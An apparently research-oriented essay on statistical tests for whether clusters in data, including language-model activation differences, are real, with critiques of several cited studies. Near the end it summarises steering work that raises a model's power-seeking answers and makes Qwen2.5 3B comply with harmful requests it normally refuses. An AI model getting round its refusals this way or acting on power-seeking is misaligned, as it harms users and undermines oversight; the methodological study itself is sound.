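Instability doesn't prove that clusters are absent either. In one of her examples, the data have four clear clusters at the corners of a square. With k = 2, some samples give a horizontal split and others a vertical one, so the partition is unstable even though the clusters are real. The same data give a stable result with k = 4.

Later work showed that stability can still be somewhat informative. Shamir and Tishby showed that the disagreement shrinks at different speeds for different partitions. When multiplied by the square root of the sample size, it settles at a value that depends on how many points lie near the boundaries between clusters. The denser the region around a boundary, the more points change cluster when the boundary moves slightly. In the elongated cloud, the cut passes through the densest part, which is why the ARI was 0.87. With a wide gap between two groups, it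 would have been almost exactly 1.

High instability therefore tends to mean that a boundary passes through dense data, as it must when k is too large and k-means splits a real cluster. Stability is weaker evidence that the boundaries avoid dense data. In some artificial counterexamples, the boundary lies in a dense region but the partition is stable because the centroids vary only in directions parallel to the boundary. Von Luxburg thinks such cases will be rare in practice. Even if she is right, the theory gives no fixed score for distinguishing one elongated cloud from two overlapping groups, and k-means also tends to be stable when k is too small.

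The result by Bubeck and colleagues is a second defence of the seed test, because it concerns the k-means algorithm people use in practice. That algorithm can stop at different local optima when k is too large, so the seed test is informative about k, but only if the researcher compares single runs. Keeping the best of a hundred restarts brings the algorithm close to the idealised one covered by the 2006 theorem.

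Consensus clustering has the same weakness, which is easy to overlook because its output looks so persuasive. For the elongated cloud, if each resample contained half of the situations, roughly nine tenths of the entries in the consensus matrix would be below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the matrix would show two clean blocks when sorted by cluster. In simulations on random data with a single peak, consensus clustering has produced apparently stable clusters for a range of values of k. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) reports that Monti's method yields many false positives and favours large k, and proposes comparing the result with results from simulated reference data.

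In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) made their clusters considerably more stable but still concluded that the neurons did not form distinct clusters. They trained networks to predict how neurons respond to images and videos, with a separate vector for each neuron, to test whether these vectors fall into distinct cell types. They added a term to the training objective that pulls the vectors into clusters, trained the networks from three different seeds and measured the ARI between the resulting partitions.

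For neurons from marmoset retinas, where biologists know that distinct types exist, the ARI was 0.96. For the visual cortex of mice, the new objective doubled the ARI compared with a standard network, but the ARI had no clear peak at any number of clusters from 5 to 60. Nellen and colleagues had expected a peak at the true number of clusters, if such a number existed. When they strengthened the pull towards clusters, plots of the vectors showed clearer groups, but the networks predicted the neurons' activity less accurately and the ARI stopped improving. They conclude that these neurons probably form a continuum.

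Stability is still worth testing, because a partition that changes with every sample cannot support a claim about modes. Von Luxburg writes that completely unstable solutions "should not be considered at all". A stable partition still needs a further test, which runs the same procedure on data that resemble the difference vectors but are known to contain no clusters.

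## Testing whether there are clusters at all

A standard significance test comparing the averages of two clusters is simpler than simulating data without clusters, but it nearly always gives a significant result, even when the data contain only one group.

### Using the same data twice

Suppose a researcher draws 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution, a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with k = 2 will cut them close to zero. The upper half then has a mean of about 0.80, the lower half has a mean of about −0.80, and the standard deviation within each half is about 0.60. A t-test divides the gap between the means by its standard error:

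t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 19

A t-test is valid only if the researcher chose the groups without looking at the numbers. Here k-means put the large numbers in one group and the small ones in the other, so the means had to differ. The t of 19 is therefore not evidence of two groups, even though researchers usually treat a t above 2 as significant.

The same thing happens with real data. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, took 600 immune cells of a single type, recorded the activity of 500 genes in each, and divided the cells into three clusters. A standard test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.)

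Splitting the data does not solve the problem. If the researcher finds the cut using 100 numbers and applies it to 100 new ones, the new numbers above zero still average about 0.80 and those below about −0.80, which gives t ≈ 13. Gao and colleagues demonstrate this failure in simulations, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) shows it too. Assigning a new point to a cluster uses the point's value, so the groups again depend on the data under test. For the same reason, a classifier that can tell two clusters apart on held-out data is not evidence that the clusters are real, because a classifier could also learn to tell positive numbers from negative ones.

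### Simulating a single group

A better test measures how good a partition the same procedure finds when there is only one group:

1. Reduce the difference vectors to far fewer dimensions than there are situations, for example to 20 principal components.
2. Compute their mean and their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each dimension and how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together.
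3. Draw 999 datasets of the same size from one Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, with that mean and covariance.
4. Run the whole clustering pipeline on each simulated dataset.
5. Count how many simulated datasets have a silhouette at least as high as the real one. Add one and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

The within-cluster sum of squares, W, can replace the silhouette, with low values counting as good. Dividing it by the total sum of squares around the overall mean, T, gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the units. (The gap statistic, a method for choosing k, also compares W with its value on simulated data.)

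In step 4, the pipeline includes every choice that depended on the data. If the researcher tried k from 2 to 10 and reported the best silhouette, each simulated dataset needs the same search. If the pipeline scales vectors to unit length, the simulation should produce unscaled vectors and scale them afterwards, because scaled vectors lie on a sphere and Gaussian samples do not. When the dataset contains several known conditions, it makes sense to test each separately, because constant differences between them may be enough to reject a single Gaussian.

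For example, the test correctly finds no evidence of clusters in the elongated cloud from the discussion of stability, which was three times as long as it was wide. Cutting the cloud in two gives a seemingly low W/T of about 0.43, but datasets simulated with the same covariance also average about 0.43.

### Why the simulation must keep the correlations

A common shortcut is to build the null model by shuffling each coordinate separately across the vectors. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates, which makes the null model too easy to reject.

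Suppose the same elongated cloud lies diagonally, so that its two coordinates rise and fall together. Shuffling each coordinate separately turns it into a roughly round cloud, for which W/T is about 0.68. With 948 vectors, the shuffled datasets would almost never have a W/T close to the real data's 0.43, so the researcher would report clusters where none exist. This error is especially likely with activation differences because one continuous factor, such as how strongly a persona affects the model, can change hundreds of dimensions at once.

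Shuffling the principal components instead avoids this problem, because they are already uncorrelated. But if the clusters separate along a single component, the shuffled data will contain the same gap, and the test may miss the clusters.

A Gaussian with the right covariance is a much better null model, but it is only one kind of continuous distribution. For points spread evenly along a line, cutting it in the middle gives W/T = 0.25, compared with 0.36 for a Gaussian. With 200 points, the test would reject the Gaussian even though the line has no gap. Distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian tend to have a higher ratio, which can hide real clusters. Rejecting the null therefore shows that the data don't come from one Gaussian, and clusters are only one possible reason.

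### SigClust and its extensions

The test needs a good estimate of the covariance, which is hard to get when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has about 6.4 million distinct entries. With 948 difference vectors, the estimated variance would be exactly zero in at least 2,637 directions and too high in others. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the largest estimated variance would be about 8.7. Clouds simulated from these estimates would be too elongated, so k-means would split them too easily and the test could miss real clusters.

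Liu, Hayes and colleagues introduced SigClust in 2008 for data with many dimensions and few samples. It defines a cluster as data from one Gaussian, splits the vectors in two with k-means and compares W/T with values simulated from one Gaussian. Rotating the data doesn't change W/T, so the simulation needs only the variances along the principal axes (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). This reduces the number of values to estimate from 6.4 million to 3,584. The original method also assumes that most directions contain only background noise with a common variance, and it raises any smaller variance estimates to that level.

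*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) describes estimating these eigenvalues as a key step that could be improved. If the estimate of the largest eigenvalue is too low, the simulated clouds are too round and the test finds clusters too often. The assumption of common background noise may also fit activations poorly, since some of their dimensions vary far more than others.

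SigClust can miss a rare mode, because k-means with k = 2 may split the large group instead of separating the small one. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) develops a weighted version for this case. It also notes that SigClust is strictly valid only when the same procedure clusters both the real and the simulated data. Some researchers instead label the real data themselves, for example by persona, and use k-means only on the simulations. The paper defends this in some cases, because k-means searches for the lowest W. Labels from another source therefore tend to give a higher W, which makes a significant result harder to get and more convincing.

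*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) extended SigClust to dendrograms. Its method tests the split at the top of the tree first and moves down a branch only if the split above it was significant. It also limits the probability of any false positive in the whole tree. Like SigClust, it compares each split with a single Gaussian, so a non-Gaussian continuum can produce a significant split.

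### The dip test on held-out projections

Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test (1985) checks whether a set of numbers has more than one peak, without assuming a bell curve. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of points at or below each value. The dip is the largest vertical distance between this curve and the closest cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution. The p-value usually comes from comparing the dip with those of samples from a uniform distribution, which is flat and so only just counts as single-peaked. Points spread evenly along a line would therefore usually pass the dip test, although they fail the Gaussian test.

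Difference vectors have many dimensions, so the researcher has to project them onto a line before applying the dip test. One way is to cluster the vectors from half of the situations, draw a line through two of the centroids, project the vectors from the other half onto it and test those projections. The held-out vectors never get cluster labels, so this avoids the error in the split t-test.

The line must come from separate data, because in thousands of dimensions it is easy to find a direction that seems to separate noise. If a researcher randomly divides 948 vectors of pure noise with 3,584 dimensions into two halves and projects them onto the line through the halves' centroids, the halves are about 3.9 standard deviations apart. A histogram of these projections has two clear peaks, while a histogram of new noise vectors projected onto the same line has only one.

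The dip test can easily miss real groups. Two bell curves of equal size and spread, when combined, have two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and a behavioural mode that appears in 5% of prompts may look like a long tail. The test can also detect two peaks when there is no gap in the data. Points spread evenly around a circle pile up at both ends when projected onto any line through its centre, even though the circle has no gaps.

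### Selective inference

Selective inference adjusts the test of means to account for an algorithm having chosen the groups. Gao and colleagues assume that each vector is the sum of its own unknown mean and independent Gaussian noise, with the same known variance in every dimension. The null hypothesis is that the average of these means is the same in both clusters. The p-value is the probability, under this hypothesis, that the centroids are at least as far apart as observed, among datasets where the algorithm finds the same two clusters.

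The test slides the two clusters together or apart along the line through their centroids and finds the distances at which the algorithm would still return them. In one example, the centroids were 4 apart, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances of at least 2.8, whereas the naive test would also include smaller distances, which could not have produced these clusters.

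For the 600 immune cells of one type, the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a dataset with 200 cells from each of three types, they were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the corrected test still detected real groups.

Chen and Witten adapted the method to k-means. They count only datasets in which every iteration of the algorithm assigns each point to the same cluster as it did in the original data, because many different sequences of assignments could lead to the same final partition. They applied k-means with k = 5 to 1,000 cells of one type. The naive test found all five clusters distinct, while the corrected test found no significant difference between any two.

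Both methods can have low power. When Gao and colleagues clustered penguins by bill and flipper length, three pairs of clusters contained different species and looked well separated, but their p-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. They explain that the centroids were only slightly farther apart than the minimum distance at which the algorithm would return those clusters.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. Researchers rarely know the noise variance, and estimating it from all the data makes it too large when there are real clusters, which lowers the power further. Chen and Witten recommend a median-based estimate, which is less inflated when the clusters differ in only a few dimensions. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) also addresses this problem. If the dimensions are correlated, researchers have to remove the correlations first, which requires a covariance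 estimate. For activation differences, rewordings of the same prompts could provide one. Chen and Witten's version covers a single run of k-means, not the best of a hundred restarts. Both methods assume independent vectors, so researchers can't pool several differences that share a baseline.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the test compares means and does not check for a gap between the clusters. Suppose the true means of the difference vectors are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the noise is tiny. The upper half has a higher average mean than the lower half, so the null hypothesis is false and the test may correctly reject it, even though the two halves are not separate modes.

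### FailureScope: shuffled columns and fixed labels

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered 1,253 test questions by which language models failed them. Its significance test raises the same issues as a test on activation data would. Each question has a vector recording whether each of 18 models passed or failed it, combined with a low-weighted vector for the meaning of its text. Saban reduced these vectors to 30 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. This gave 25 clusters with a silhouette of 0.119.

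To defend this modest score, Saban shuffled each model's results separately across the tasks, kept the original cluster labels and recomputed the silhouette. Over 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette averaged −0.085 and never reached the observed value. That value was 0.140, from a second run of the pipeline that produced 23 clusters, so the test did not assess the partition that scored 0.119.

Keeping the labels fixed makes the test very easy to pass. HDBSCAN fitted the labels to the real data, so they no longer match the data after shuffling. The 200 numbers from one bell curve would pass too. Splitting them at zero gives a silhouette of about 0.55, and shuffling them under the same labels lowers it to about 0. If the researcher drew new numbers from the bell curve and clustered them again, the silhouette would return to about 0.55.

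Running UMAP and HDBSCAN on 99 shuffled copies of the data would be enough for a p-value as low as 0.01. Saban argues that 1,000 runs would take up most of the experimental budget without changing the conclusion, but there is good reason to think that the conclusion could change. UMAP can split a continuous cloud of points into separate groups, so the shuffled data might also form neat clusters.

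Shuffling the columns separately also removes every correlation between models. If tasks differ only in difficulty, models will tend to fail the same ones, and this single continuous factor could be enough to beat the null. Missing data could have a similar effect. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. All tasks from those three benchmarks therefore have the same values for those twelve models, a pattern that separate shuffling breaks up.

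The test shows that the labels fit better than they would if the models failed tasks independently of each other, but it does not rule out a single scale of difficulty as the explanation. A more informative test would simulate passes and failures under a null where they depend only on each task's difficulty and each model's ability. It would keep the missing entries in place and run the full pipeline on every simulated dataset. Saban also reports an average ARI of 0.99 between clusterings of resampled tasks, but data without clusters can give stable partitions too.

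### Curveball Steering: peaks without a null model

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the best steering direction depends on where an activation lies. Their method uses kernel PCA, which maps the activations through a nonlinear function and then finds the main directions of variation. The method takes a step in the new space and maps the result approximately back to an activation.

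To examine the steering directions, Raval and colleagues took activations from layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B on questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. They moved every activation by the same small step in the kernel space, mapped the result back to activation space and subtracted the original activation. The distribution of cosine similarities between these displacements and the average direction had several peaks, and a two-dimensional plot showed separate groups. They interpret this as evidence that the desired steering directions are clustered.

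Unlike differences between two prompts, these displacements have directions that depend on the fitted map, which can create groups from continuous data. For example, suppose each activation is a single number a from one bell curve centred on zero, and the map sends it to the point (a, a²) on a parabola. Moving a small step straight up from that point and then returning to the nearest point on the parabola increases a if a is positive and decreases it if a is negative. The displacements therefore point in two opposite directions, although the activations form a single group. Polynomial kernels like the one in *Curveball Steering* include squared terms of this kind.

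In another analysis, Raval and colleagues used k-means to cluster the activations for one type of answer and found that each cluster's steering vector differed from the overall one. Some variation between the vectors is guaranteed, because k-means chooses clusters with different averages and the steering vectors are computed using those same averages.

The plots show that the displacements are not all parallel, but without a null model they don't rule out a single continuous cloud of activations. To test that, a researcher could simulate activations from one Gaussian for each type of answer, refit the kernel map each time and compare the dip in the simulated cosines with the dip in the real ones.

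The steering results provide separate evidence that curved paths can help. On Llama 3.2 1B, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight direction. But the straight direction did better on corrigibility, with a gain of 21 points compared with 17 for the curved method. Corrigibility is the behaviour that Raval and colleagues chose to illustrate the clustered directions.

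### Types or a gradient

Failing to find clusters doesn't mean that the difference vectors are all alike. They may vary along a gradient, and a model with discrete types can be surprisingly hard to distinguish from one with a continuous factor. Both can have the form

d = m + z v + e

where m is the mean, v is a direction and e is noise. In a mixture model with two equal types, z is either −1 or +1. In a factor model with one factor, z comes from a standard normal distribution and can take any value. In both models z has mean 0 and variance 1, so the difference vectors have exactly the same average and covariance. PCA therefore cannot tell the models apart. The evidence has to come from the shape of the distribution, in particular from how many vectors lie between the two types.

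A researcher can compare the models on held-out data:

1. Divide the data by situation into a training half and a test half.
2. Fit PCA on the training half and apply it to both halves.
3. Fit mixtures with several numbers of types and factor models with several numbers of factors, using only the training half.
4. For each test vector, compute the logarithm of the probability density that each fitted model gives it, and average over the test half.
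5. Repeat with other random divisions and compare the averages.

A higher average means the model predicts new vectors better. Extra types or factors usually raise the score on the training half, but they raise it on the test half only if they capture something that generalises.

The difference in scores depends heavily on how far apart the types are. Suppose two equal types lie on opposite sides of the mean, each two noise standard deviations from it. The mixture beats the factor model by about 0.17 per vector, or about 82 over 474 test situations. If each type is only one standard deviation from the mean, the advantage falls to about 0.01 per vector, or 5 in total, which errors in fitting the models could easily hide.

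A mixture can also score higher when there are no types, because many small bell curves side by side can approximate almost any distribution. If the vectors are spread evenly along a line, a mixture with many components can score up to about 0.18 per vector higher than a single bell curve, nearly as large a gap as in the example with two well-separated types. A gradient is the more likely explanation when the score keeps improving as the researcher adds components, and the components line up next to each other with no sparse regions between them. The comparison is fairer if z in the factor model can follow other continuous distributions, such as a flat one. The researcher can also include a model with separate types and a gradient within each.

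A gradient also describes the data better than clusters do when a vector's position along the gradient predicts the model's response and knowing its cluster doesn't improve the prediction. For example, replies might become steadily more flattering from one end of the gradient to the other, with no jump at the boundary between clusters.

A gap between groups may exist only because of which prompts the researcher wrote. Two strongly worded personas can produce two well-separated groups even if personas in between would produce difference vectors in between. To check this, the researcher can write personas of intermediate strength, or personas that combine the two, and add their difference vectors to the data. If the new vectors fill the gap, the original groups were two ends of a continuum. If they fall into one group or the other, the case for separate types is much stronger.

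## Choosing the number of clusters

A dataset can contain gaps at several scales, so more than one value of k may be right. Suppose the difference vectors form four groups, one for each of two kinds of agreement and two kinds of praise. The average distance between two vectors is 1 within a group, 3 between the two groups of the same type, and 20 between agreement and praise. The clusters are nested, so k = 2 and k = 4 are both correct.

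The number of clusters also depends on what counts as a cluster. HDBSCAN may group a long, curved set of points into a single cluster, while k-means or a mixture model may need several to cover it.

### Where k comes from

A researcher may fix k in advance because of a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who writes three personas may set k = 3 and check whether the clusters match them. This avoids searching over values of k, but a good match at k = 3 doesn't show that the data have exactly three groups. If two of the personas each contain two modes, the match can be perfect even though k = 5 describes the data better.

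Without such a hypothesis, the researcher can select k from the data using one of the criteria below. Trying several values of k makes a good score more likely to arise by chance, so any null simulation has to repeat the search.

A third option is to choose the k that works best for some purpose, usually steering, as measured by the model's behaviour on new prompts. The clusters don't need gaps between them for this to work. Five local directions may steer better than one average direction even if the activations form a smooth curve, because five short lines follow a curve more closely than one long line. Better steering is therefore a good reason to use five clusters, but it isn't evidence that the model has five behavioural modes.

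### The elbow and the silhouette

The elbow method plots W, the within-cluster sum of squares, against k, the number of clusters. W falls as k grows, and the researcher looks for the bend in the curve after which adding clusters reduces W only slightly.

The curve can bend sharply even when there are no clusters. For points spread evenly along a line, the lowest W with k clusters is 1/k² of its value with one cluster. It falls to 25% at k = 2, 11% at k = 3 and 6% at k = 4, which looks like an elbow at 2. Real clusters can also be hard to see on the plot. If two round clusters in 1,000 dimensions have centroids 10 standard deviations apart, they don't overlap, but separating them lowers W by only 2.4%. Researchers usually judge the bend by eye, so two people may read the same plot differently.

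Another common method is to choose the k with the highest average silhouette. This always gives at least two clusters, even when the data come from a single bell curve, because the silhouette compares each point's own cluster with the nearest other one.

The silhouette also tends to be highest at the coarsest level of nested data. In the example with agreement and praise, a typical vector at k = 2 has an average distance of about 2 to its own cluster and 20 to the other one, which gives a silhouette of 0.90. At k = 4 the distances are 1 and 3, so the silhouette falls to 0.67, even though all four groups are real.

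### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced the gap statistic in 2001. It compares W with its values on reference data that have no clusters:

Gap(k) = average of log W*(k) − log W(k)

W*(k) is the within-cluster sum of squares for a reference dataset of the same size, drawn uniformly from a box that covers the real data. A large gap means that k clusters fit the real data much better than they fit the reference data.

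The researcher then chooses the smallest k for which

Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s(k + 1)

The one-standard-error rule accepts an extra cluster only if it raises the gap by more than the margin s(k + 1). This margin is the standard deviation of log W*(k + 1) across the B reference datasets, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B). The rule can return k = 1 because W is defined for a single cluster.

It does so for a single bell curve on a line. Cutting the bell curve in two lowers its W to 36% of the original value, but cutting the uniform reference in two lowers its W to 25%. The gap therefore falls by about 0.37 between k = 1 and k = 2.

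The result depends on the shape of the box. In the earlier example, an elongated cloud lies diagonally across two dimensions. If the sides of the box follow the original axes, the box is a square, and cutting it in two lowers W to 63% of its original value, compared with 43% for the cloud. The gap therefore rises by about 0.38, and the rule wrongly rejects a single cluster. Tibshirani and colleagues also proposed a box that follows the principal components. That box is long and thin like the cloud, so the gap falls by about 0.27 and the rule correctly returns one cluster. The second box is much safer for activation differences because their dimensions are often correlated.

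The rule can also choose too few clusters when clusters are nested, because it stops at the first k that satisfies it. The gap may peak at k = 2, dip at 3 and rise again at 4, so the whole curve is worth plotting.

### Prediction strength

Prediction strength (Tibshirani and Walther, 2005) builds on the split-half comparison used to test stability. The researcher randomly splits the data into a training half and a test half, groups each half into k clusters, and also assigns every test point to its nearest training centroid. For each test cluster, the researcher calculates the share of pairs of points that have the same nearest training centroid. The lowest of these k shares is the score for that split, and prediction strength is the average score over many random splits.

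The usual choice is the largest k with a score of at least 0.8 or 0.9. The score is always 1 for a single cluster, so this method can also return k = 1.

Taking the lowest share prevents one large, stable cluster from hiding instability in the others, but it makes rare modes hard to detect. If a test cluster has five points and one moves to another cluster, only 6 of the 10 pairs stay together. The score for that division is at most 0.6, however stable the other clusters are.

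Like other measures of stability, prediction strength can be high when there are no clusters. At k = 2, the elongated cloud with 948 vectors scores about 0.88, which passes a threshold of 0.8. With four times as much data, it would score about 0.94 and pass the stricter threshold.

### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies to mixture models:

BIC = p log n − 2 log L

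L is the model's maximum likelihood, p is its number of free parameters and n is the number of independent data points. A lower BIC is better in this version, though some software reverses the sign. Adding components never lowers the maximum likelihood, so the first term penalises the extra parameters. BIC can also be computed for a model with one component, so k = 1 can have the best score.

The BIC penalty depends on the shape each component may take. Suppose there are 948 difference vectors in 20 dimensions. If each component has its own full covariance matrix, an extra component adds 231 parameters and improves the BIC score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 0.83 per vector. In the previous comparison between two types and a gradient, the types were four noise standard deviations apart, yet treating them as types raised the log-likelihood by only 0.17 per vector.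 With this penalty, BIC could easily miss real groups.

If all components are instead round and the same size, an extra one adds only 21 parameters and needs to gain only 0.08 per vector. But the model then needs several round components to cover any elongated or curved group, so BIC may give far too many clusters. In both cases, BIC selects the number of components that fits the distribution well with few parameters, and its formula doesn't require gaps between them.

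### When the criteria disagree

Here are invented results for one set of difference vectors. The last column is the average ARI between single k-means runs with different seeds.

| k | Silhouette | Gap | Margin s | ARI across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not defined | 0.62 | 0.02 | not informative |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
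| 5 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The silhouette score is highest at k = 2. The gap statistic selects k = 1, because the gap at k = 1 (0.62) is more than the gap at k = 2 minus its standard error (0.58 − 0.02). Runs with different seeds produce very similar clusters at both k = 2 and k = 4.

The stability and silhouette results don't contradict the gap statistic. K-means can be stable on data without clusters, and the silhouette score is undefined for k = 1, so it can't be used to compare one cluster with several.

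The researcher can report that k-means divides these vectors reproducibly into two or four parts, that two parts have the higher silhouette, and that the gap statistic gives no evidence of more than one group. The researcher could also reasonably use either partition to summarise the data, for example by reading typical prompts from each part. The results don't support a claim that there are two modes, and reporting the silhouette without the gap statistic would be misleading. The results also don't prove that there is only one mode, because the gap statistic can miss a small or overlapping group.

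### The two clusters of the Artificial Hivemind

A dispute about metaphors shows how much the number of clusters can vary in practice. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to "write a metaphor involving time", 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Their evidence was a two-dimensional plot of text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text.

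*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models, collecting 750 responses on each of 12 topics, including love, silence and food. A plot of this kind shows only the first two principal components, which captured 25% to 41% of the variance. Capturing 90% took 60 to 110 components.

They then applied three methods of selecting k to embeddings with many more dimensions: HDBSCAN, BIC for a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions (bell curves on a sphere), and the eigengap. The eigengap method takes the graph from spectral clustering and looks for the largest jump between consecutive eigenvalues of its Laplacian. If the jump comes after the fourth eigenvalue, for example, the graph has about four well-connected pieces.

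| Method | Clusters per topic, over 12 topics |
|---|---|
| BIC, 128 dimensions | 22 to 41 |
| BIC, 256 dimensions | 20 to 52 |
| HDBSCAN | 6 to 17 |
| Eigengap | 4 to 23 |

Every method gave more than two clusters for every topic at these settings. The counts vary too much to establish a specific number, and Schaeffer and colleagues rely only on the finding that there are more than two. They acknowledge that BIC can split groups too finely when the data has many dimensions. In one check on the topic of time, solutions with 32, 66 and 67 clusters had nearly the same BIC.

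Newer models might simply write more varied metaphors, so a further analysis used 2,150 responses about time that Jiang and colleagues had shared. These came from 43 models, a different set from the 25 in the original plot. BIC gave 42 or 44 clusters, HDBSCAN gave 5 and the eigengap gave 4.

At coarser settings, HDBSCAN found exactly two clusters (with a minimum cluster size of 50 instead of 15), and so did the eigengap (with each point linked to 50 neighbours instead of 20). Sample size also affected the counts. In random subsets of 15 models and 750 responses, BIC gave only 16 to 18 clusters, HDBSCAN gave 2 or 3 and the eigengap gave 1 to 3. The subsets contained fewer models, which may explain part of the drop, but BIC would also add components as the sample grew if it were approximating a continuous distribution. The cluster counts alone are therefore weaker evidence against the original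 description than they appear to be in the first table.

The text provides better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each response, without using the embeddings, and record everything the response compared time to. A separate instance that saw only the text relabelled 100 responses from each collection. Its main label matched one of the original labels for all 100 of the new responses and 96 of the older ones.

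In the new collection, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors.) In Jiang and colleagues' collection, the river appeared in 90.2% of responses, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Both collections have one dominant theme and a long tail of rare ones.

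Much of the tail comes from a few models that answered with a list of metaphors. Of the 617 new responses that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The effective number of themes, the exponential of the entropy of their shares, was 1.86. The individual shares show no second large theme, but the effective number alone could have suggested two clusters, because two equally common themes would give a value of 2.

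The responses are still concentrated under the corrected description, as Jiang and colleagues reported. The correction matters in practice because a model that already produces some less common metaphors can produce more of them when the prompt asks for originality. The relabelling is limited because one language model did almost all of it and nothing determines how finely to divide the themes.

These vectors represent finished text, while activation differences describe a model's internal response to a change in the prompt. The same lesson applies because a clustering algorithm receives only a table of numbers in both cases. Its settings and the sample size affect the number of clusters in the same way, and two principal components can leave out most of the variation. Someone who finds two clusters of sycophancy should likewise read the prompts and replies in each, since one "mode" may be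 a mixture of rare cases.

### Emotions at k from 2 to 35

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) clustered activations, not activation differences, in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*. They gave 36,308 Reddit comments to seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and asked which emotion each comment expressed. Human annotators had assigned every comment one of 28 labels, such as fear, nervousness or neutral. Iyer and colleagues ran k-means on the activations at the last position of the prompt, for every k from 2 to 35.

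The silhouette was highest at k = 2 in all seven models. The two clusters largely separated positive from negative emotions, with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the two groups' accuracies) between 0.78 and 0.84. Across three seeds, the ARI at k = 2 ranged from 0.69 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.99 for Gemma 2 2B, so the partition with the best silhouette was not fully reproducible in every model.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) with the human labels gave larger values of k, depending on how fine the labels were. The table shows how many clusters the models needed to reach 95% of their highest AMI for each set of labels.

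| Human labels | Clusters needed |
|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 13 to 17 |
| 7 emotion families | 3 to 6 |
| 4 types of sentiment | 2 to 4 |

We would expect this if the structure were nested, with finer distinctions inside a broad division into positive and negative. But the highest AMI for the 28 emotions was only 0.17 to 0.21, so the clusters matched those labels poorly at any k. Simple classifiers could still predict the labels from the activations well above chance, so the activations contained information about the finer distinctions even though these didn't form separate clusters.

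The silhouette result is weaker evidence than its consistency across seven models suggests. The search started at k = 2, so it could not have returned a single cluster, and a continuous scale from negative to positive could also produce a maximum at 2. Iyer and colleagues note that fine distinctions may lie in a continuous or hierarchical space that k-means captures badly.

### A rule for breaking ties

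Several values of k often score almost equally well, and a written rule for choosing among them makes it easier to resist picking the one that gives the most interesting clusters. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that when groups of three language models talked to each other for 1,000 rounds, the range of meanings stayed narrow while the vocabulary kept growing. To see what their text embeddings distinguished, they clustered 300 embeddings for each of five models, using spherical k-means with k from 2 to 10 and 30 random starts for each k.

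Their rule had four steps:

1. Find the highest average silhouette, and treat any k within 0.005 of it as tied.
2. Discard solutions that contain very small clusters.
3. Check stability across the random starts with the ARI.
4. Choose the smallest k that remains.

The rule uses only the embeddings, so the researchers could not choose k to get the clusters they expected. They say the random starts were prespecified but don't say the same of the rule, which matters because a rule written after seeing the results can favour one of them. Anyone who adopts the rule should state it in advance, along with the minimum cluster size and the minimum ARI.

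In a search for behavioural modes, the second step could remove the rare mode of interest. k = 1 is also missing from the candidates again. Kong and colleagues treat the clusters as a discrete description of a continuous space, not as separate states. The centroids were close together, with an average cosine distance of 0.16. Cluster membership depended more on which conversation a text came from than on whether it came early or late. With only three conversations per model, the 300 embeddings are far from independent.

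### More clusters and better steering

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, chose k for its usefulness. Their method, CHaRS, uses k-means to divide activations from harmful prompts into k clusters and activations from harmless prompts into another k. It then matches the two sets of clusters using optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another while keeping the distances moved as short as possible overall. Each matched pair of centroids gives a steering vector. CHaRS steers a new activation by adding an average of these vectors, weighted towards the clusters nearest to it. With k = 1, the only vector is the ordinary difference in means.

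One experiment tested how often steering could make Qwen2.5 3B comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The success rate showed no clear correlation with k, although several values above 1 did better than k = 1. The best result was 95.2% at k = 15, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary method, a difference of six requests out of 104. Picking the best of many values of k on the same requests would exaggerate the gain. Still, CHaRS beat the single vector in all seven models with this type of steering, which suggests that using several directions helps.

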